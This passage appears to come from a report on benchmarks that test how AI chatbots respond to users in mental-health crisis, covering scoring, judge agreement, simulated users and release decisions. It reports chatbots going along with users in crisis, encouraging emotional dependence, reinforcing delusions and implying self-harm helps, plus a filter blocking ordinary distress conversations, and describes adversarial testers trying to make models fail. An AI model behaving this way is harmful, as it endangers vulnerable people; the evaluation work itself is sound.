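Rein and colleagues tested 25 models available in mid-2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, the median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, also from Meta, came last with 41.2%. Example answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote. Muse Spark 1.2's replies met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, compared with 2.3% for the median model.

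The exact ranking isn't very reliable. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored too close together for the test to separate them. Longer replies also tend to score higher, since they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, against 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length dropped it from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably overcorrects, because a safety plan takes space. But the score also doesn't account for how hard 747 words may be for someone in crisis to read.

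The criteria fall into seven dimensions, and the models did far better on some than on others:

| Dimension | What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Say that it isn't a clinician or a replacement for care | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| De-escalation | Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Actionable resources | Give the right crisis service or safety step | 70.3% | 86.6% |
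| Identification | Recognise the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Harmless response | Suggest nothing dangerous or illegal | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoiding moralising | Not shame or talk down to the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The very low score for disclaimers matters least, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every rubric whether or not the case called for one, and clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight. The weakness in de-escalation is more serious, because calming someone down is central to crisis support. The models also did not do noticeably better as the danger grew, averaging 70% when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was acting on it.

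The most quoted result is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one resource the clinicians had asked for. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. The invented reply above would count as one of these failures because it recognises the danger but gives no crisis line.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations counted in the 35.3% and found that 94.5% offered some route to another person, such as a friend, a doctor or a different service. The remaining 5.5% works out to about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis, so the 35.3% overstates the share of people whom a chatbot left without help. In roughly a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had suggested a route earlier and didn't repeat it in the final reply. The scoring treats that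 as a failure, although someone who has just been given a number may not want it again two messages later.

The models seem able to do better. For each criterion a model had failed, the researchers showed it two replies, its own and a clinician's that met the criterion. When told the criterion, the model could nearly always pick the reply that met it, but otherwise it usually preferred its own. Such cases made up 85% of the lost points. This suggests that developers could fix much of the problem by changing what they train models to prefer, if they agree with the clinicians about what a good reply contains. Part of the preference may be for a familiar style, however, since models chose the other reply over their own more often when another model had written it.

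A refusal should not automatically count as safe. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the testers. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts at conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that checked only for harmful content would have passed every empty reply. The empty replies also distorted the comparison with the newer Fable 5.1, which scored two points higher overall because it returned far fewer of them. On the conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse.

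DistressBench's resource criteria assume the user is in the United States, and all its conversations are in English. Every simulated user is in distress, so the benchmark can't measure how a model treats users who aren't, such as a student or a novelist. To measure that, a developer would also need to test the model on harmless messages that resemble those from users in distress.

### Checking an automated judge against clinicians

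Such a test requires hundreds of thousands of judgements, more than anyone could pay clinicians to make, so most testers use a language model as the judge. Models can score replies too generously. In RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain's team reported that models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than experts did. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, the three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated replies in 24 invented scenarios 0.61 to 0.86 points too high on average.

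Narrow criteria leave less room for this kind of generosity, because checking whether a reply names a crisis line takes less judgement than deciding whether it is "appropriate". DistressBench also uses three judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and takes the majority verdict on each criterion. Llama was the most lenient and Gemini the strictest. All three were among the models tested, but Rein and colleagues found no sign that a judge scored its own company's models more generously.

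To check the panel, three clinicians separately scored replies to 75 of the conversations, for a total of 2,908 judgements. The simplest comparison would be the percentage of judgements on which two raters agree. But raters who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

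A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 83.4% of judgements. Given how often they said "met", chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53.9%. Their kappa was therefore (0.834 − 0.539) ÷ (1 − 0.539), or 0.640. The panel's kappa with the individual clinicians averaged 0.732.

So the panel agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The panel's verdict is a majority of three, which cancels out many of the unusual judgments any single rater makes, while a comparison of two clinicians includes the unusual judgments of both. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean the panel judges crisis care better than a clinician. The researchers had also picked the best of 455 possible panels, but this barely raised agreement, since kappa was still 0.726 on conversations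 left out of the selection. The panel can reasonably stand in for one more clinician on these criteria, but it can't settle questions on which clinicians themselves disagree.

One such question is what counts as recognising distress, on which the clinicians agreed only 75.1% of the time. The criteria didn't specify whether the chatbot had to name the danger or could just act on it. Better wording would probably improve agreement. Clinicians using the rubric of VERA-MH, a test built on simulated conversations, reached an agreement score of 0.77, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

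Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The clinicians agreed on 92.8% of the disclaimer criteria, but their kappa was only 0.274 because replies almost never contained a disclaimer, which made chance agreement very high. A tester should publish the percentage agreement beside kappa.

The choice of judge affects the models' scores more than their ranking. When Rein and colleagues rescored the replies with three different judges, the models stayed in almost the same order, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. A company with a pass mark of 70% could pass or fail depending on which judges it used, so it should choose them before it sees the results.

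A more basic problem is that a high DistressBench score is only weak evidence that clinicians would be happy to send a reply to a real person, though it is good evidence that the reply contains what they asked for. Clinicians also said whether they would send each reply. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, only slightly more than the 58.2% met by those they wouldn't, and the clinicians rarely agreed about which replies to send.

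### Where short exchanges stop being informative

Models scored 74.2% on DistressBench's single messages and 68.5% on its longer conversations. The lower score may reflect harder conversations rather than the decline that OpenAI has admitted occurs in long chats. The researchers tried to measure the decline directly by having clinicians rate the safety of individual replies within a conversation, but the clinicians' agreement was barely above chance (kappa of about 0.03) and the researchers dropped the ratings. Three fixed messages are also a poor imitation of someone who talks to a chatbot for hours, because the simulated user can't react to what the chatbot writes.

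DistressBench includes a separate set of 20 long transcripts, each about 40 exchanges. Human testers held these conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and tried to make it fail. They succeeded in 18 of the 20, although the same model passes ordinary single-message refusal tests. Most often, the chatbot went along with the user during a crisis, in 15 conversations. It also encouraged emotional dependence in ten and reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten. The testers were skilled and persistent, and half the transcripts concerned psychosis, so 18 in 20 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary long conversations go wrong. The labels apply to whole transcripts, so they don't mark where the chatbot first failed.

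## Testing long conversations with simulated users

Testing only a chatbot's first reply can miss most of what goes wrong later in a conversation, because later replies also depend on everything the user and the chatbot have already written. Some users don't mention suicide until they have been talking for a while. Harm can also build up from replies that would each pass a test. For example, reassuring an anxious person once is kind, but doing it thirty times may teach them that they can't cope without the chatbot.

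In the SIM-VAIL test, one language model plays a vulnerable user and talks with the chatbot being tested. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, scored each exchange in 810 such conversations and found that the chatbots' behaviour grew more concerning as the conversations went on. In some conversations the concerning behaviour began early and persisted, in some it increased gradually, and in others it increased and then declined.

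Part of the rise came from the simulated users, who were trying to cause a failure. When the researchers went back to the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and softened the user's message just before it, the chatbot gave a safer reply. A chatbot's earlier replies also affect its later ones, though the effect in this experiment was modest. When the researchers instead replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next replies improved by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale over five exchanges.

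### Four ways to test length

*A fixed script* sends every chatbot the same prewritten user messages. This makes results easy to compare and repeat, but the script can't react to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks whether the user is alone and the next message is about work, the conversation stops making sense. Rein and colleagues checked a sample of DistressBench's scripts, most of which have three messages, and required the next user message to plausibly follow the chatbot's reply at least 90% of the time. If one in ten of these steps failed, a three-message script would stay plausible throughout 81% of the time, but a 40-message script would do so less than 2% of the time.

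*Human testers* can react to a chatbot's replies, and they notice weaknesses that nobody planned to test. They produced DistressBench's long transcripts. But human testers are expensive, no two of their conversations are the same, and they may fall back on the same few tactics. The work also exposes them to hours of distressing material.

*Continuing a real conversation* tests a chatbot on what people actually write. Anthropic did this by having Claude take over real conversations partway through. However, another model or an older version may have written the earlier replies. In that case, the test shows whether the chatbot can recover from mistakes in those replies, but not whether it would have made them itself. Few people outside the companies have access to such conversations, and using them raises privacy concerns.

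A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person at risk. It can respond to whatever the chatbot writes, and a developer can run thousands of conversations before each release. K-Bench, the largest test of this kind, has 25,000 conversations, which would take human testers 12,500 hours at half an hour each.

The main doubt about simulated users is whether they behave like the people they represent. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH* early simulated users that wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Users this articulate make the chatbot's job too easy. A simulated user may also disclose suicidal thoughts too readily, so the test shows whether the chatbot can respond to danger but not whether it can detect it.

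VERA-MH, SIM-VAIL and K-Bench all connect simulated users to chatbots through an API, so they don't test the banners, stored memory or human review that a consumer app may add.

### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how chatbots respond to possible suicide risk. The May 2026 version has 100 personas with different ages, histories and circumstances. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk, and ten are at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend running two conversations per persona, each of up to 30 turns.

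A second language model then judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. For each of these five dimensions, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, starting with those about the most serious failures. The first failure it finds sets the rating, so a good opening can't make up for a dangerous reply later. Testing one company's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026.

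The evidence that these ratings match those of clinicians comes from an earlier version with ten personas. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, researchers ran 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and three clinicians rated each one. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the automated judge and the clinicians' majority view.

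When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", probably because a single answer can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The automated judge missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the most harmful category, depending on the model used.

By the judge's ratings, the chatbot did not properly check in 45 of the 90 conversations whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. In 50, it seriously failed to guide the user to human help, for example by leaving out a crisis line. Information about possible suicide methods appeared in only two.

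Spring Health, which sells mental-health services to employers, created VERA-MH. The company employed all six clinicians and all of the validation study's authors, who also hold equity in it. Sharing an employer may have made the clinicians agree more than others would. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the test when they choose AI tools. The company could gain from setting the standard that competing products must meet, even if the standard is a good one. Anyone can inspect the published code, but a validation study with outside clinicians would be more reassuring.

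### SIM-VAIL

SIM-VAIL covers mental health more broadly and puts the chatbot under more pressure. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief, help with a risky plan, or an exclusive relationship with the chatbot. This produces 30 simulated users, each of which had three conversations with each of nine chatbots.

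Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It had to stay in character and try to bring out an unsafe response, but never ask directly for instructions for self-harm or violence. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania. An agreeable chatbot can reinforce such users' delusions or encourage their reckless plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, which makes Grok.

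Claude's lead calls for some caution because Claude models also played the users and judged the results. When the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles, its score worsened to 1.90, which is still better than any other chatbot's original score. But only Claude was retested, so these scores aren't directly comparable.

Twenty-seven doctors also rated a sample of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated only moderately with one another (0.41) and with the automated judge's (0.49), so the judge was about as reliable as another doctor. Each chatbot's average is more reliable than any single rating because it is based on 90 conversations.

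One of the two lead researchers works for Microsoft's AI division and the other is a paid consultant to it. Microsoft also paid for the doctors' ratings. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

Vowels and colleagues, who created K-Bench, object that SIM-VAIL limits conversations to ten turns and stops them once the chatbot fails. Weilnhammer and colleagues extended the shorter conversations to ten exchanges and got almost the same results. This answers the objection to stopping early, but not the objection to the ten-turn limit. The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so the scores don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

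### K-Bench

K-Bench, published in September 2026, tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, each combining a model, a system prompt and a reasoning setting. Every configuration talked with each of the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 faced at least one of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse) and 40 faced none. The researchers based the patients on accounts by people who had lived through such problems, then systematically varied the details.

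GPT-4o played every patient and revealed any risk gradually. It also scored the conversations against a 47-item rubric. In a validation set of 151 transcripts, its scores matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items compared.

Combined-risk scores ranged from 52.39 for Granite 4.0 H Micro, a small IBM model, to 96.11 for Claude Fable 5. The score combines clinical judgement, which means recognising a risk and interpreting it correctly, with risk exploration, which means finding out more about it. The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for risk exploration, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The combined score understates this weakness, because a model with 100 for judgement and 80 for exploration scores about 90 overall.

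Suppose a woman writes that she has started drinking before work and sometimes thinks her children would be better off without her. A chatbot that takes this seriously and offers a crisis line has recognised the risk. To explore the risk, it would also have to ask whether she is thinking of killing herself, whether she has a plan, whether she has felt this way before and what has kept her safe. Her answers show how urgently she needs help and what kind. QPR, a suicide-prevention training for the public, begins with a question about suicide. VERA-MH found the same weakness in mostly older models, which makes K-Bench's result more credible.

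More questions aren't always better, though, because someone who chose a chatbot to avoid consequences may take a string of questions as a formal assessment and leave. K-Bench measures whether the chatbot covers the topics clinicians want covered, but not whether users then seek help or come to less harm.

*Extra reasoning* did not raise scores on average. In 30 comparisons of the same model with the same prompt, a higher reasoning setting raised the combined-risk score 9 times and lowered it 21 times. The average change was −0.58 points, small enough to be chance. OpenAI moves distressed users to a reasoning model, partly because such models resist manipulation better. K-Bench doesn't measure resistance to manipulation, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's rationale, but its results give little reason to expect a reasoning model to ask better questions.

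A therapeutic prompt, which asked for warmth, reflective listening and short questions, raised the score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. The average gain was 0.11 points, and it would have been slightly negative without Granite 4.0 H Micro, which gained 17.91 points. Llama 4 Maverick, another low scorer, gained 3.76 points, while Nemotron 3 Super lost 6.09 in one setting. The prompt told models to let risk emerge in the conversation instead of screening for it, so a large gain in risk exploration would have been surprising. A prompt that told models to ask about suicide directly might do better.

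### Why K-Bench and DistressBench give such different scores

K-Bench's configurations averaged about 96 out of 100 overall, while the median model on DistressBench scored 71.4%. The tests differ in almost every respect:

| | DistressBench | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the user | Nobody: clinicians wrote the messages in advance | Language models playing 100 personas | Claude Sonnet 4.5, trying to cause a failure | GPT-4o playing 200 patients |
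| Usual or maximum length | One or three user messages | Up to 30 turns | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 20 turns |
| What the judge scores | The final reply, against a rubric for that case | The whole conversation, by its worst failure in each dimension | The whole conversation and each exchange | The whole conversation, on 47 general items |
| Chatbots tested | 25 | 4 | 9 | 33, in 125 configurations |

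The choice of models doesn't explain the gap. Llama 4 Maverick came last on DistressBench with 41.2%, yet scored 95 overall on K-Bench with the default prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored between 94 and 98 on K-Bench, but human testers got it to fail in 18 of 20 long conversations.

The more important difference is what each test counts. K-Bench scores every conversation on much the same general questions and gives half credit for partial success. It doesn't score anything the conversation didn't reach, so a chatbot loses no points if it runs out of turns before suggesting a safety plan. DistressBench's clinicians listed the specific items they wanted in each case, such as a named crisis line, and replies are scored on whether they include each item.

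DistressBench also scores only the final reply, whereas in K-Bench a chatbot can meet a criterion at any point in the conversation. When Rein and colleagues tried counting criteria met in any reply, another 13.5% of criteria passed. This difference in scoring could account for roughly half the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

The simulated user probably makes K-Bench easier as well. If a chatbot asks a vague question, GPT-4o, playing the user, can answer it and reveal a little more, which gives the chatbot another chance. A scripted user sends the next message regardless of what the chatbot asked.

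The near-perfect scores seem to reflect items that almost any current model can satisfy. A lenient judge is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o's ratings matched the clinicians' consensus on all 1,270 items compared for clinical judgement. The clinicians presumably found little to fault either.

Although their scores differ more than their findings, both benchmarks show that models recognise danger more reliably than they act on it. K-Bench found that models ask too little about risk, and DistressBench found that they leave out crisis resources and steps to calm the person. Neither benchmark alone would have shown both problems clearly, because DistressBench has no separate dimension for asking about risk and K-Bench has none for calming the user. A developer who looked only at the overall K-Bench score would conclude that almost nothing needed fixing.

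A chatbot could also give a dangerous answer to one patient in a hundred and still have an average score of 99. Even if none of K-Bench's 160 conversations with patients at risk went badly wrong, the true failure rate could be nearly 2%. VERA-MH is better suited to finding such rare failures because it bases its rating on the worst one.

All three tests with simulated users are much shorter than the use described in the lawsuits. The longest runs for 30 turns, compared with 40 exchanges in DistressBench's long transcripts and the hundreds of messages a day that the Raines allege.

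### Whether the simulated users are realistic

In the VERA-MH validation study, clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' main complaint was repetition.

A more serious problem was that the simulated users didn't disclose their thoughts as instructed. Each persona had a low, moderate or high level of disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing. The errors were split almost equally between users who seemed too open and users who seemed too guarded. Because the test can't reliably produce a guarded user, it can't show whether a chatbot would notice one. The ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk more often, 71.6% of the time. When they didn't match, the user usually seemed less at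 risk than intended.

The researchers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they said earlier, which seems to reduce the repetition. The new users can also leave if the chatbot stops being useful, and many do, apparently in frustration. Belli and colleagues suggest a separate study of how realistic the conversations are, but they point out that nobody has settled what to compare them with. Clinicians know therapy sessions best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

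SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better. The 27 doctors who rated their messages gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% clearly artificial. However, each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time. The ratings therefore show that a real person might write such a message, but not that a real conversation would develop the same way over ten exchanges.

K-Bench compared its simulated patients' words with those of real people in 50 conversations with Amanda, a mental-health chatbot. It split the text from both groups into pieces of about 20 words, converted each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the two sets were. They overlapped substantially.

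But the studies that supplied the Amanda conversations had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could compare those conversations only with simulated patients who weren't at risk. The result can't show whether GPT-4o plays a suicidal person realistically, which matters most for this benchmark. The real users were also speaking aloud, and 20-word pieces can't show when or why someone decides to reveal something. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the simulated patients are a "realistic and controlled basis" for comparing chatbots, but their comparison with real users doesn't support calling the 160 patients at risk realistic.

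A better check would use real conversations that involve suicidal thoughts, from users who agreed to share them for research. Slingshot AI had such conversations for its audit of Ash. Clinicians could read whole conversations, real and simulated, and try to tell them apart.

### Whether to publish the test

If a model trains on a benchmark's questions or answers, its score may rise without the model becoming safer. This is called contamination, and it can happen on purpose or by accident, when a developer collects text from the internet.

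VERA-MH's code, personas and rubric are public, and SIM-VAIL's creators are releasing their software and data, so others can repeat the tests and look for mistakes. Both tests generate new conversations on every run, so a model can't just memorise the answers. But Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still train a model to do well with the fixed personas, or run the test several times and report the best result.

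Vowels and colleagues publish K-Bench's methods and scores but withhold the simulated patients' instructions, the timing of their disclosures, the scoring examples, the transcripts and the code. Developers can't easily train on the withheld material, so a rising score is more likely to mean real improvement.

Outsiders can't check the test itself because its full wording is secret. The average for clinical judgement was 99.8, so the items may have been too easy, but readers have to trust a team with commercial ties. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the platform, and its chief technology officer led the study jointly with his wife, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton. The engineer who led the software work later joined OpenAI, which had no part in the study. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, but the secrecy makes this harder to check.

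The simulated patients may also become less secret over time, because testing a model through a company's API means sending their messages to that company or its hosting provider. K-Bench plans to add new patients, which would help.

Rein and colleagues are publishing half of DistressBench's 718 conversations and keeping the other half private, but will score models on the private half on request. A model that does much better on the public half has probably been trained on it. Splitting the conversations this way seems the best of the three arrangements, because outsiders can judge their quality without seeing all of them. VERA-MH could do the same by keeping some of its personas private.

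### Other languages and minors

VERA-MH, K-Bench and DistressBench are all in English, and SIM-VAIL acknowledges that its profiles don't capture the range of languages and cultures among real users. VERA-MH's personas mainly reflect people in the United States. Belli and colleagues warn against translating the test automatically, because people refer to suicide indirectly in ways that differ between languages. Crisis services also differ by country, so a chatbot that always recommended 988 could do well on DistressBench's resource criteria and be no help to someone in Brazil.

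Coverage of minors is also limited. The VERA-MH validation study left out users under 18 to keep the test simpler, although Belli and colleagues cite a finding that one in eight American adolescents and young adults uses chatbots for mental-health support. K-Bench's published results aren't broken down by age.

DistressBench includes minors in 209 of its 718 conversations, and models scored almost the same on these as on the adult ones (70.7% against 71.0%). But the rubrics for minors don't require the different kinds of help a minor needs, so a reply could score well without suggesting that a 14-year-old talk to a parent or school counsellor. These conversations are also short, so they can't show how a chatbot would treat a teenager who had been confiding in it for months.

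## Deciding whether to release, and watching afterwards

Test scores can't guide a release decision until someone has decided what score is good enough. Shortly before a launch, some scores are usually better than last time and others are worse, and the product team wants to keep the launch date. A sound procedure sets out in advance how such mixed results will affect the decision.

### Turning scores into a decision

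The developer should choose the pass mark before seeing the results, because people who already know that the new model scored 88% will find reasons to call 85% acceptable. A single average is also a poor pass mark, because it can hide rare but dangerous replies. Self-harm tests need separate limits on the worst failures (such as method information or help with a suicide note) and on over-refusal, plus a minimum for useful steps such as asking whether the user is in danger.

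The low end of a test score's margin of error should meet the pass mark. If the pass mark is 90%, a score of 94% give or take 7 points shouldn't pass, because the true rate could be 87%.

Companies already use thresholds for other dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures the model against defined levels of ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same for hacking, and because the model reached the top level, the company had to strengthen its protections. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's card reports scores but gives no threshold that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI writes that it tests the model on its own "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar", but does not define that bar numerically.

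A developer needs both a fixed minimum score and a comparison between the new model and the current one on the same test. A fixed score can mislead because developers keep making their tests harder, so 90% on last year's test may be a worse result than 70% on this year's. The comparison solves that problem, but used alone it lets performance decline gradually, since five releases in a row can each be slightly worse without any one of them looking alarming.

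Companies have released models that they knew handled self-harm worse than earlier ones. Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it reported that the reasoning version did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts containing images. OpenAI was right to disclose this, but neither company said in its notice who accepted the risk or why the launch couldn't wait.

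Someone should be able to delay a launch and be required to sign the reasons for going ahead. At Google, the Launch Review forum approves new models, and separate reviews cover the applications built on them (Google, 2026). A committee can bring in more expertise than one person has, but its members can easily assume that somebody else looked at the results of the suicide-safety tests. A named member should be accountable for those results, preferably one whose job doesn't depend on the launch date.

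### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 has unusually detailed self-harm scores. The single-turn test covers seven languages. In the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's character and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation succeeds only if the model under test behaves appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single-turn, API | Single-turn, Claude's website | Multi-turn, API | Multi-turn, Claude's website |
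|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.91% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The single-turn scores are too close to perfect to distinguish between the models. Fable 5.1 went wrong at some point in 40% of the longer conversations on the API, where it had no system prompt. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to add their own safeguards.

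The margins are wide because the test is small. If they are 95% margins, Fable 5.1's two multi-turn scores are each about as precise as a score from 45 independent conversations. On Claude's website, the fall from 100% for Fable 5 to 94% for Fable 5.1 would then mean roughly three failures against none, a difference chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 94% to 90%, Anthropic would need about 720 independent conversations with each model. Comparing a new version with the old one is a good rule, but a test of this size can catch only a large decline.

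Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts, and their notes are more informative than the percentages. Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, something K-Bench found most models do too little. It didn't promise that a crisis line would never contact the emergency services. But it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and it mildly amplified users' accounts of bad experiences with crisis services. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that GPT-4o had a much worse form of this last fault.

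Anthropic rewrote part of the system prompt before launch to correct these habits, with partial success. The published website scores come from a "near-final" prompt, so the released product may have differed slightly from the one tested. Even small differences can matter, because the system prompt was the main difference between the two configurations, and the score rose from 60% to 94%. An engineer editing the prompt for an unrelated reason might undo some of that gain, so a developer should repeat the self-harm tests after every change to the prompt, memory or model.

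Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that, apart from crisis banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. Cantor and colleagues had found a large gap between the two on the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic found one in its own test. All three results could be right, because Transluce scored 14 kinds of behaviour, and a system prompt may not mention several of them. Anthropic's experts wrote both the test and the goals it checks, and the company then adjusted the prompt to fix the problems they had seen, so some of the 34-point gain may not extend to situations the experts didn't think of.

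OpenAI's Astra card, published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. One set of test conversations covers self-harm and violence in cases where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran this set with and without the safety notes that ChatGPT carries over from earlier chats. Another set tests the stricter rules for teenagers. OpenAI also uses simulated users that try to make the model fail.

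OpenAI's main measure is the "safe completion" rate, the share of replies that don't break the company's rules, so a cold reply can count as safe. OpenAI draws the hard test cases from real conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it tests the model without the product's outer safeguards.

The card also shows why a release file needs a list of corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publication, when the model was already in use. It had set up the earlier run incorrectly.

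Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* is much harder to interpret. It lists changes from an earlier model, such as −3.1% for text safety, but not the rates themselves. A change of three points means little to a reader who doesn't know whether the model started at 4% or 40%. The rows cover broad subjects such as text, images, several languages and unjustified refusals, so a problem with suicide could go unnoticed in any of them. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same system and specifies that the scores come from automated tests, not human evaluation or red teaming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is much longer and has sections on outside testing and on monitoring after launch. Its assessment of misuse starts with weapons and hacking.

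These documents go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI followed the Astra card with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Four cards in eleven weeks leave clinicians little time to read transcripts, so a company has to automate most of its tests and have clinicians review only what looks different.

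### Comparing the scores with last year's

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. That cut failures by about 61%. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* used a more lenient measure, whether the reply avoided disallowed content. On messages showing an intention to self-harm, the August model scored 87.4% and the October model 93.3%, which cut failures by about 47%. A company could truthfully advertise either result for the same update.

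The score on a new mental-health test rose far more, from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI had created that test for the same launch and used language models to grade it. The company most likely trained the model on the things the test measures, since the score rose 65 points in seven weeks. There is nothing wrong with that, but the score is then a better guide to what OpenAI set out to fix than to how the model handles anything else.

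Anthropic's figures from December 2025 are even easier to misread. Anthropic found that, without a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Nine months later, Fable 5.1 got 60% in the same configuration. It is more likely that the test became harder than that Claude became much worse, since Anthropic updates its evaluations between system cards. But an outsider can't tell, because the September table contains none of the three older models. Keeping one old model in every table would solve this with little extra work.

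### What a perfect score still allows

Suppose a chatbot goes through 1,000 tests without a single dangerous reply. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

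The rule of three approximates this calculation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

OpenAI's estimate of people with signs of suicidal planning or intent came to 1.2 million a week. If each had one conversation comparable to a test, the limit would be:

0.003 × 1,200,000 = 3,600 people a week.

The true number could be zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 3,600 dangerous conversations a week. Lowering that limit to ten people would take 360,000 clean tests.

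Real tests are also less informative than this, because they aren't independent. Developers usually write a few scenarios and generate several conversations from each. Anthropic's test of political influence operations, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations apiece. If a model handles one conversation well, it will probably handle the other nine from that scenario well too. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

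effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

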